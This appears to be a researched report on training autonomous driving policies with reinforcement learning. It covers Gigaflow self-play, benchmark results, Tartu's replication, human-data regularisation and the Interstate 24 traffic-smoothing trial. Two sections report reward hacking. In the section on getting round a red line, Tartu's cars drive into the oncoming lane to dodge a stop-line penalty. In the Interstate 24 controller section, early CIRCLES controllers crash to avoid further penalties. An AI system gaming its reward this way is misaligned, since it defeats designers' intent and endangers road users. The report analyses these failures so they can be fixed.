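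Better models of lane changing can help a policy transfer to more realistic roads. In *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained cars on a single simulated lane and tested them in more complex traffic. The policies transferred much better when the training road was free of boundary effects and included imitation lane changes at about the right frequency. Kreidieh, who had helped to put 100 automated cars on a highway at once before writing his thesis, warns in it that an inaccurate traffic model may invalidate whatever a policy learns from it.

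Under these formulas, SUMO's default drivers always keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, so a learned car can halt at the entrance to a bottleneck without being hit from behind. Real drivers follow more closely and sometimes look away, so a car that stops where the road ahead looks clear might cause rear-end collisions that the simulation cannot produce.

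## Self-play training and benchmark tests against recorded traffic

A policy trained among scripted drivers can learn to rely on their scripted behavior. Self-play replaces those drivers with copies of the policy, but the copies may settle on habits that no human shares. Researchers therefore also run closed-loop tests on scenes from recorded traffic, with road users that the policy did not encounter in training.

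### One network for every road user

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes self-play training on a far larger scale than earlier experiments. Apple's Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. It costs about $5 per million kilometres, or roughly $8,000 in total.

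Instead of camera or laser-scanner data, each road user in the simulator receives numbers describing its own motion, the lanes and road edges around it, the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of the 20 nearest others, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, each road user picks one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk. The simulator stretches and mirrors eight synthetic CARLA maps into 128 variants. Each road user starts at a random place and heads for a random destination, sometimes by way of up to three waypoints.

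A single network of about 3 million parameters controls every road user, from pedestrians to trucks, and PPO trains it on the experience of them all. Road users differ in size, responsiveness and reward. At the start of each drive, the simulator draws most of a road user's reward weights at random and gives them to the network as extra inputs, a technique called reward conditioning. The network learns to drive recklessly when the collision weight is near zero and carefully when it is high. Because it receives the weights of the road user it is controlling but not those of the neighbours, it has to cope with reckless drivers that it can't identify in advance. After training, the designer picks a driving style by fixing the reward weights. For example, lowering the weight on red lights makes the car more willing to run them.

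The simulator also makes up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

Some skills appeared only after a great deal of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion, every car merged reliably.

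The network learns almost nothing from most of this experience, since a car that drives straight along a clear road does about as well as the critic predicted. The program therefore discards the samples whose advantage is close to zero, about 80% of the total, and learns from the rest. This made training 2.3 times faster. It also helps the network learn from rare events, because the remaining samples come from moments when the car did much better or worse than expected.

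### What Gigaflow rewards

The table gives the reward terms, with speeds in metres per second and $w$ for a random weight.

| Event | Reward | Range of $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint, or the destination at under 3 m/s | +1 | |
| Collision | −($w$ + 0.1 × speed) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −$w$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −$w$ | 0 to 1 |
| Each breach of a limit on acceleration or jerk, per step | −$w$ | 0 to 0.1 |
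| Driving against the lane's direction | Up to −0.025 × (1 + speed) a second | Random |
| Straying from the lane centre, or reversing | Up to −0.0075 a second, times the distance in metres when straying | Random |
| Moving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 a second | Fixed |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 a second | Fixed |

The reward has no term for following distance or time to collision, so the cars have to learn safe gaps from the collision penalty. Even at the most careful setting, the penalty for a crash at 50 km/h is only 4.4, which a car can make up by reaching five goals.

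The discount factor is 0.999 and each training step lasts 0.3 seconds, so a crash 20 seconds ahead keeps 94% of its weight. Even this mild discounting can make running a red light worth more than waiting. If a car's expected future rewards are worth 10, waiting ten seconds at the light lowers their value by about 0.33, while waiting a minute lowers it by about 1.8, which is more than the largest penalty for running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training. They report that the cars also wait at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

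### Three benchmarks

CARLA's routes are one to three kilometres long and include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The driving score is the share of the route the car completes, reduced for each infraction. The nuPlan and Waymax tests start from recorded traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. In both, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model drive the other cars, which follow lane centres in nuPlan and the recorded drivers' paths in Waymax.

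Gigaflow had trained on none of the benchmarks' recordings or scenarios, though it had trained on variants of CARLA's maps. It beat the best earlier driver on each:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier driver |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The earlier CARLA figures come from Apple's own runs of a specialist driver that also receives exact positions. The Waymax score is Apple's own combination of progress, collisions and road departures.

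The nuPlan result is weak evidence of skill in traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hand-written planner scores 92.1 on the benchmark by following its lane and checking for collisions. The collision counts are more informative. Gigaflow had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute none to their policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. The benchmark's automatic scoring gave the car 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so it must have counted most or all of the 15 against the car.

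In Waymax, the Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. About 104 were caused by the simulated traffic, for example when a vehicle swerved into the car, and about 78 happened in scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already touching. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that the policy was at fault in the remaining five and could have avoided them. They were grading their own policy, but they published videos of every collision. Replayed human driving has a collision rate of 0.61%, higher than Gigaflow's 0.43%, which suggests that Waymax can't distinguish between good drivers at this level.

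### Three million kilometres among copies

Apple also let Gigaflow's cars drive among themselves for longer, and they covered over 3 million kilometres on average before one collided or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of driving in San Francisco.

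These figures aren't comparable, because the simulated traffic contains almost none of what makes driving dangerous. Every other driver is a copy of the same network, with its weights set for caution. Each car knows the exact position and speed of up to 40 others. All road users are roughly car-sized, so there are no pedestrians or cyclists. For this test, Apple also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the cars decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and added a 10-centimetre safety margin around them. The cars averaged about 20 km/h. The simulator does count contacts too minor for a police report, but this disadvantage is small compared with the advantages.

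Waymax suggests how much the collision rate depends on the other drivers. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test covers under 4,410 kilometres, and five avoidable collisions works out to one in less than 900 kilometres. Many of those scenes contain errors in the recorded data or strange behaviour by the simulated traffic, so this figure is no better as an estimate for real roads. But the same network produced both figures, which differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

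### The Tartu attempt

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build on Gigaflow at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They plan to run a policy on a real car in the city, so they trained in the open-source simulator PufferDrive on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They used two networks, one with a memory of recent moments and the other a Transformer, which relates every object in the scene to every other.

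Early versions of the policy steered so badly in CARLA that they made no real progress. The cars improved once the simulator multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a factor hidden from the policy, between 0.9 and 1.1, which forced the policy to correct itself as it drove. A real car also differs from its simulated model, so this kind of hidden variation should matter on the road too.

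The finished cars still scored far below Gigaflow in CARLA:

| CARLA routes | Tartu, with memory | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

In Waymax, the two Tartu networks collided in 4.3% and 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. This doesn't refute Apple's results, because the Tartu networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training. The network with memory trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57 years, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. The Tartu networks also hadn't trained on CARLA's maps.

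The low CARLA scores come largely from broken traffic rules. The Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across all three sets of routes, a rate broadly similar to Gigaflow's. But it ran many stop signs and red lights, and each violation lowers the score.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations to see what had happened:

- In 62%, there was nobody at the intersection, or nobody the car needed to give way to.
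- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs, so the researchers designed the reward not to penalise crossing either without stopping. The cars learned fairly well to avoid hitting anyone at intersections, which the reward did cover, but a driver who expects a car to halt at a stop sign can't know that it will slow down only if it needs to.

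In a further test, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the line had almost no effect. Two copies of the policy can settle who goes first by watching each other's movements, whereas a human on the main road expects to have priority.

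The car was similarly inconsistent in yielding to pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already walking, it usually passed behind them but drove across in front of them in 15% of cases.

### Getting round a red line

The red-light violations include a clear case of reward hacking. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of them and found that about 84% occurred while the light was changing, after the car had already crossed the stop line. CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. The Tartu simulator penalises a car only for touching a red line, so these cars were following the rule they had trained on.

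In the other 16%, about 18 cases, the car moved into the oncoming lane and drove round the stop line. A stop line in the simulator spans only the lane that enters the intersection, so a car that passes beside it gets no penalty for running the light. This is worse than an ordinary violation because the car enters the intersection on red and on the wrong side of the road.

Sisask and colleagues suggest closing this loophole with an additional penalty for driving through the intersection itself while the light is red. Finding the loophole required watching the recordings. Gigaflow had very few red-light violations even though, as far as the Tartu team could tell, it models lights and their penalty similarly. The team has no explanation for the difference.

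### How soon a car earns back a crash

The indifference test, which finds the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally, is easy to apply to Tartu's reward. The calculation is this report's own. A collision costs

$$C\,(1 + 0.1\,v)$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $C$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. At the highest weight, which the Tartu team used in its tests, a crash at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) costs about 2.4. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, and waypoints lie on average five seconds apart at the speed limit, or about 70 metres at this speed. The car makes up for the crash by reaching 9.6 waypoints, which takes about 660 metres.

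A car that crashed every 660 metres would therefore score about as well as one that never moved, if it could carry on after each crash. That distance falls between the figures for the two reward functions that passed the audit's comparison of crashing and parking, which were 110 and 1,020 metres per collision. Such a car would crash about 3,000 times as often per kilometre as the drunk teenager. The smaller terms hardly change the result.

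Yet the trained cars crash much less often than that, for two reasons. The first is that a crash at this weight ends the drive and, as with Hoel and colleagues' truck, forfeits all later rewards. A car at 50 km/h earns 0.05 a second from waypoints. With a discount factor of 0.999 and Tartu's steps of 0.1 seconds, earning that reward indefinitely is worth about 4.9. A crash therefore loses the car about 7.3 in total instead of 2.4.

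The second is that careful driving reduces the car's total reward very little. If the car brakes for a crossing vehicle and loses three seconds, all its future rewards arrive three seconds later, which lowers their value by about 0.15. Braking is therefore worthwhile whenever the risk of a collision is above 0.15/7.3, or 2%. In a simulator where the car knows every vehicle's position and speed, most encounters are either clearly safe or clearly heading for a crash, so a 2% threshold is low enough to get nearly all of them right.

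This reward fails when the risk of a collision is small but real. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 1,000 passes, too late for the car to stop at full speed. The expected collision penalty per pass is 7.3/1,000, or about 0.007, while the penalty for slowing enough to lose one second is 0.05. The best policy under this reward therefore doesn't slow down, and it hits a child about once every 1,000 passes. A human driver would slow down. The Tartu simulator doesn't hide road users behind obstacles, so its cars could pass every test in it without revealing this flaw.

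In Tartu's training data, vehicles with collision weights below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include such a vehicle. Above 0.1, raising the other driver's weight made little difference. For leaving the road, the weight stopped mattering above 0.25. This fits the theory that in a predictable world, raising a penalty beyond a modest level adds nothing.

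### Unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether policies trained in self-play can drive among drivers they had not trained with. They trained policies in PufferDrive for 100 billion steps with two different rewards. The simple one rewards reaching the goal and penalises collisions and leaving the road. The detailed one follows Gigaflow's table, but with a collision weight of 3 instead of 0.5 and added terms for comfort, lane keeping and direction. They then tested each policy on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, first among copies of a self-play policy and then among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model.

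With the simple reward, the car had almost no at-fault collisions in self-play traffic. Among formula-driven cars, which drove differently from it, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve with more training. The detailed reward gave the same pattern, with an even larger gap between the two kinds of traffic.

The next table shows at-fault collisions as a share of the 1,000 scenes for the simple-reward car, the hand-written planner that does well on nuPlan, and a hybrid that hands control to the learned car only when the planner finds no acceptable path.

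| Surrounding traffic | Self-play car | Hand-written planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% |

Replayed drivers can't react, so they hit or block a car that departs from the recorded course. The last row therefore exaggerates the danger. The third row is the fairer guide to human traffic because the imitation model does react. In that test, the learned car had nine times as many at-fault collisions as it had among self-play traffic.

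The planner has low collision rates because it drives too cautiously. Among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, it reached its goal in only 25% of scenes, compared with 80% for the self-play car and 77% for the hybrid. In busy traffic, the hybrid was about as safe as the planner and made most of the progress of the self-play car. It is a small-scale example of leaving safety to a rule-based component, though it still collided more often than the planner among cars that imitated human drivers.

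Gigaflow uses reward conditioning to avoid overfitting to one kind of driver, and Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a conditioned network. Set to a normal driving style, it had at-fault collisions in 3.7% of the busy scenes among formula-driven cars, only slightly below the 4.0% for the simple-reward car without conditioning. The two networks also differ in their actions and rewards, and the conditioned one had a tenth of Gigaflow's training. Conditioning may need Gigaflow's scale to help much, or much of Gigaflow's robustness may come from Apple's other measures, such as including blind and erratic drivers in training. Gigaflow's code is not public, so nobody outside Apple has run its policy in this test.

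The conditioned network makes it easy to change one reward weight at a time without retraining. The table shows the changes from the normal style, which averages 8.95 metres per second.

| Change | At-fault collisions | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal style | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s |
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s |
| Penalty for short time to collision removed | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s |
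| Speed limit halved to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s |

Cutting the collision weight tenfold had little effect. One reason is that the penalty also includes 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, so at the average speed it fell only from 3.9 to 1.2. With 1,000 scenes, chance could also account for a difference between 37 and 49 collisions. Halving the speed limit made the car a quarter slower and uncomfortable braking far more common, but it prevented hardly any collisions, which suggests that most of them had little to do with speed.

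Greater variety among the training partners seems to help more. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own physics and rewards. Pedestrians, for example, get no reward for following lanes, and a car's penalty is doubled for hitting one. On 80 difficult scenes with jaywalkers, roadworks and dense lane changes, the resulting car scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 54.2 for a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On a larger set of 335 scenes the scores were 70.1 and 66.7, so the benefit is concentrated in the hardest encounters. Chang and colleagues warn that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules missing from the reward may never emerge from self-play, as happened with Tartu's stop signs.

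### Thirty minutes of human driving

Copies of a policy can develop conventions that work perfectly among themselves but confuse everyone else. Designers can try to prevent this by adding reward terms, as Apple did, or by using recordings of human driving to keep the policy close to human habits. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPACER* why a reward for arriving makes cars rush. Many simulators remove a car once it reaches its goal, and discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. Within the reward, only the risk of a crash discourages hurrying.

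Their remedy was to reward the car at every step for actions that are likely according to a large model of human driving. This raised a self-play policy's realism score from 0.710 to 0.741, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how simulated speeds, gaps and positions compare with recorded ones. The method still needs a great deal of human data, because the model was trained on Waymo's whole training set.

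Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little would do. They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of recorded driving and froze it. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and added a penalty for departing from the imitator. If the imitator chooses action $a$ with probability $\tau(a)$ and the policy with probability $\pi(a)$, the penalty is proportional to

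$$\sum_a \tau(a)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the imitator brakes 80% of the time in some situation and holds its speed 20% of the time. A policy that does the same has a sum of 0, while one that brakes 20% of the time and holds its speed 80% of the time has a sum of 0.83. Statisticians call this kind of term a regulariser. It pulls the policy towards human choices where the reward differs little between actions, but a strong enough reward can still override it.

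The table compares cars driving among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes. "Success" means that the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| With 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| With 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| With 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
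| With 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation alone, 52 days of driving | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data helped little further. But the cars left the road more than twice as often, so the overall success rate stayed the same. The remaining collisions were milder. The share involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which serious injuries become much more likely, was 23% for the self-play car and 2% with the human data.

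The cars trained with human data also drove more like people. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for cars trained by self-play alone. Their average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6, and their sideways distance from 2.4 metres to 1.3. In the videos, Cornelisse and colleagues found that the cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at intersections. On their version of the realism scale, the score rose from 0.680 to 0.725, compared with 0.755 for the imitation model.

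This is good evidence that a little human data moves a policy towards human habits, but it measures those habits narrowly. The 30 minutes come from the cars that made the recordings, not from the ordinary drivers around them, and the replayed drivers can't react to an odd manoeuvre. A car that trained directly against replayed drivers collided with them in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes, but collided in 0.8 to 1.2% when driving among copies of itself. A close fit to the recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well a car gets along with drivers who react. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the cars with human data still had at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases, though in a few of those a replayed car cut in too sharply for any driver to avoid.

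## Trials on real roads

A simulated car can crash thousands of times while it learns, but on a real road somebody has to step in before the car hits anything. In one early trial, that person also provided the reward.

### A safety driver as the reward signal

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow its lane on 250 metres of private road. They call this the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. The car had one forward-facing camera and did all its computing on board. The policy received the camera image, speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. It learned with the actor-critic method of Lillicrap and colleagues, in which one network outputs continuous commands and a second estimates their Q-value.

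The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. A drive ended when the safety driver took control or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Apart from discounting, the return was therefore the distance driven before an intervention. This reward needs no map, no measurement of the car's position in the lane and no weighting of separate terms.

A safety driver intervenes before a crash would happen, and the intervention ends the drive, so to keep driving the car has to stay within that driver's safety margin. Kendall and colleagues found in their simulator that ending drives at the first sign of trouble led to a better policy. The drawback is that the car learns one person's judgement, and a more relaxed driver would have trained it to drive differently.

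| Driver | Training | Interventions in the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Policy trained on raw images | 35 drives, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Policy trained on compressed images | 11 drives, 15 minutes | 0 |

The table gives the best result for each method. For the last row, another network learned during the same session to compress each image into a short list of numbers. By the rule of three, one 250-metre run without help rules out only a rate of more than one intervention every 83 metres, so the trial is evidence of fast learning but provides almost no evidence of reliability.

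The reward leaves out most of what makes driving difficult. It doesn't depend on reaching a destination, so the car could earn more by avoiding hard manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain. Uncomfortable or illegal driving lowers the reward only if the safety driver intervenes. All interventions count the same, whether the car was drifting onto the verge or heading for a cyclist.

The trials excluded other traffic. When another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver ended the attempt, and an "undo" command restored the network to its state before that drive, so the car learned nothing from meeting other vehicles.

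Kendall and colleagues point out that the signal also weakens as the car improves. At this speed, a car that needed help once every 10 kilometres would receive one intervention an hour. Rare crashes pose the same problem, but interventions are more common than crashes, so the problem sets in later. By the end of 2019, Wayve (2019), the company that published the video of the experiment, was describing work on imitation learning.

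### The Interstate 24 controller

In the largest trial, the learned policy had a much narrower job in much busier traffic. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with carmakers, sent 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth stop-and-go waves. A policy trained with PPO ran on 97 of the cars, all Nissan Rogues. It adjusted the speed and following gap of each car's own cruise control while a hired driver steered. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system.

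The policy also received target speeds from a central server, the speed planner, which combined commercial traffic data with reports from the fleet. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, give the reward for each step as

$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2\,(v - v_{\text{plan}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4\, g$$

Here $a$ is the car's acceleration, $v$ its speed and $v_{\text{plan}}$ the planner's target speed. $E_i$ is the fuel vehicle $i$ is burning, averaged over the learned car and the simulated human drivers behind it. The last term, $g$, is 1 if the gap to the vehicle ahead is too short or too long, and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for collisions.

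The consortium arrived at this reward by trial and error, the method Knox and colleagues found in their audit, but Jang and colleagues also published the failures.

| Version | Main changes | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and for acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties, and opened large gaps |
| 2 | 1 point added per step, and a penalty for gaps outside the limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most versions used more fuel |
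| 3 | Fuel use of 24 following cars included, and a longer planning horizon | No crashes, and fuel economy 20% better, but the car kept the longest gap allowed |
| 4 | A small penalty for long gaps, and target speeds from the planner | Reasonable gaps, and fuel economy 23% better |
| 5, used on the road | Control through the car's cruise control, and a penalty for missing the target speed | Reasonable gaps, and fuel economy 23% better |

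Version 1 had only negative rewards, so crashing early raised the total reward, as the theory of collision penalties predicts. Version 2 added 1 point per step, but a step still scored below zero whenever its penalties added up to more than 1. Version 3 changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change stopped the crashes.

Including the cars behind the learned car matters because some of the version 2 policies saved fuel for the learned car but none for the traffic as a whole. Collective rewards matter in the bottleneck studies for the same reason.

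### A simulator made from recorded drives

The consortium drove an instrumented car along a 14.5-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24 and recorded its speed, because modelling the whole highway would have meant simulating thousands of vehicles and calibrating their behaviour. The training set contains 60 of these drives, totalling 772 kilometres and 8.8 hours. In the simulator, a lead vehicle replays one of the recordings, and a car driven by the learned policy follows it in a single lane. Behind that car are 24 others that use the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that make waves grow from car to car.

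This setup runs 2,000 steps a second and starts from traffic waves that occurred on that road. Its weakness is that the traffic behind the learned car still follows a formula. Jang and colleagues tested the final controller in three kinds of conditions, with learned cars making up 4% of the traffic. The ranges in the table come from two versions of the speed planner.

| Conditions | Fuel economy, miles per gallon | Throughput | Mean speed, mph |
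|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | 37.9 → 46.0–49.2 | Up 2–3% | 40.1 → 39.2–39.3 |
| Bottleneck | 33.6 → 34.6 | Up 15% | 11.6 → 12.7 |
| Free-flowing traffic | 36.9 → 36.8 | Up 1–2% | 71.9 → 72.1–72.2 |

In stop-and-go waves, the traffic used 17 to 23% less fuel per mile, but the road carried barely more vehicles. In a bottleneck, the main gain was in throughput. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) report fuel savings of over 15% with the same 4% share of automated vehicles, on recordings with many waves. On another congested recording, the deployed controller improved fuel economy by only 9%, so the benefit depends heavily on the traffic.

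The final controller uses one network below 60 mph and another above it. The low-speed network did best in congestion, but in free-flowing traffic it slowed everyone from 72 mph to between 47 and 52 mph, because a reward that penalises fuel use encourages slow driving. The consortium therefore used two networks instead of finding one set of weights that suited both conditions.

The best hand-written controllers in these simulations also cut fuel use in traffic waves by about 15% and raised throughput at the bottleneck by over 13%, so learning accounts for only part of the gain.

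### Limits around the network

Jang and colleagues first built a version that commanded acceleration directly, and added two fixed rules. If the gap grew beyond 120 metres or 6 seconds, whichever was longer, the car had to accelerate. If a modified time to collision fell below 6 seconds, it had to brake at 3 metres per second squared.

The modification makes the rule respond to tailgating even when speeds match. The rule compares the leader's speed with the car's own speed increased by 4/30 of its value plus 1 metre per second. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, the rule treats the learned car as travelling at 35. It therefore brakes when the gap is below 6 × 5 = 30 metres, a headway of 1 second.

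The version on the Nissans had less direct control, and it relied on other protections:

- The factory cruise control kept a gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds and did the braking.
- The software kept the speed setting within 5 mph above and 15 mph below the car's average over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. At 40 mph, the network could therefore ask for anything from 25 to 45.
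- The hired driver switched the system on and could take over. Off the highway, the car went back to its normal cruise control.

The network on these cars received only a yes-or-no signal for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead, so it could not observe the distance to that vehicle. The reward penalised bad gaps in training, but on the road the factory system was responsible for keeping a safe gap.

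### One week in November

On the Monday of the test, more than 80 cars ran their ordinary cruise control and five ran the learned controller. Engineers found delays in the cruise control's response in those five cars, along with a planner that supplied only default values and a speed setting that jumped to 59 mph when the car stood still. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. The learned controller ran on more than 80 cars on Wednesday and Thursday, and on 100 on Friday.

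The controller was meant to work only in the westbound lanes, and its software first determined direction from changes in latitude. When a car stood still in a jam, small GPS errors could make it appear to be heading the wrong way, so the controller could switch off in the traffic it was meant to improve. The team replaced this test with one that compared the car's position with a map and determined its direction by a vote over the last ten positions.

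Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023) report in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* that the fleet drove 36,616 kilometres in 1,022 hours. These totals include driving with ordinary cruise control on Monday and stretches that people drove themselves. At most 58 westbound cars had the experimental control active at one time. On Friday between 7 and 9 a.m., the test cars made up 2.0 to 2.7% of all vehicles, or up to 3.6% of vehicles in the three lanes they used.

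Drivers also had to choose to use the system. Lee and colleagues found that the controllers were active 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. They attribute the increase to drivers' growing comfort and better communication with the cars, although the schedule published by Jang and colleagues lists the planner's server as responding slowly or not at all on Thursday.

### What the cameras recorded

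The highway has 276 cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles, and software turns their video into a path for each vehicle. But nobody can observe what the same traffic would have done without the cars using the learned policy, and traffic varies so much from day to day that Jang and colleagues decided against measuring the effect on fuel use by simply comparing days.

The researchers instead sorted vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active learned car. From Wednesday to Friday, vehicles close behind one drove more slowly on average, varied their speed less and used fuel at a lower rate than vehicles further back. In slow traffic on Friday, the determinant of the covariance matrix of speed and acceleration, a measure of their spread, was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a learned car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The determinant grows with the square of the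 area that the data cover, so the area was about 16% smaller close behind a learned car.

The results are consistent with smoothing, but there are other explanations. Drivers decided when to switch the controller on, and they may have done so more often in calmer traffic. The fuel figures are estimates of fuel burned per second, from a model based on each vehicle's speed and acceleration. A slower car can burn less per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 1.0 gram a second at 10 metres per second uses 100 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 1.1 grams a second at 12 metres per second uses about 92.

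Lee and colleagues calculated fuel use per distance for the traffic as a whole. Their maps show waves travelling backwards along the highway on both Wednesday and Thursday, as they had expected with so few cars with learned controllers. They point to a patch of high fuel use at about 8:25 on Wednesday, where every nearby controller was inactive. But the patch runs from 5.0 to 6.5 kilometres, and the same maps show extra fuel use on an uphill section from 5 to 6 kilometres, so the hill explains at least part of it. A wave earlier that morning is a better example of the pattern expected from smoothing, though it is only one wave. It weakened as it passed two active cars, grew through four inactive ones and weakened again at several active ones.

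Jang and colleagues also compared the distribution of speeds on Friday with those on Monday and Tuesday. They report less variation on Friday in the text, but more in the caption of Friday's chart. The comparison would be weak either way, because there was only one day of each kind and the weather was bad on Tuesday.

An earlier test of a single car gives a clearer measurement. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a Toyota RAV4 using a hand-designed rather than learned controller in dense traffic on a four-lane highway. Speed variance over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car was half that in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and the oscillations reappeared at about 600 metres.

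The Nashville fleet seems to have been spread rather thin. Nice and colleagues estimate that a test car passed any given point every 22 seconds on average. If the cars were evenly divided among three lanes, one passed every 66 seconds in each lane, and at 10 metres per second the test cars in a lane were about 660 metres apart. At most, just over half the cars were active at once, so the active cars were even farther apart.

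A longer trial could compare many days with the controllers on to many with them off. The same cameras recorded nine weeks of weekday rush hours in 2024. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses these recordings to estimate how much perfect or partial smoothing could reduce emissions, but the traffic it analyses included no cars with learned controllers.

### Why the road differs from the simulator

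A policy can fail on the road because its measurements are worse than in training. The Nissans provided no acceleration data, for example, so the software estimated acceleration from changes in speed over 0.1 seconds. An error of 0.1 metres per second in one speed reading becomes an acceleration error of 1 metre per second squared. Averaging four successive estimates cuts the error to 0.25 metres per second squared, but the result lags the car's motion by a fraction of a second. Images cause a similar problem. Compressing them made little difference in the simulator of Kendall and colleagues, but on the real road, where scenes were more complex, it cut the training needed from 35 drives to 11.

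Delays are the second difference. The network changed the cruise control's settings by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons, and the car took time to respond. The planner's commercial traffic data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes. A car at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in that time, more than half the length of the stretch with cameras. Lichtlé and colleagues found in simulation that their controllers still worked without information from further down the road, which is reassuring because the server often failed.

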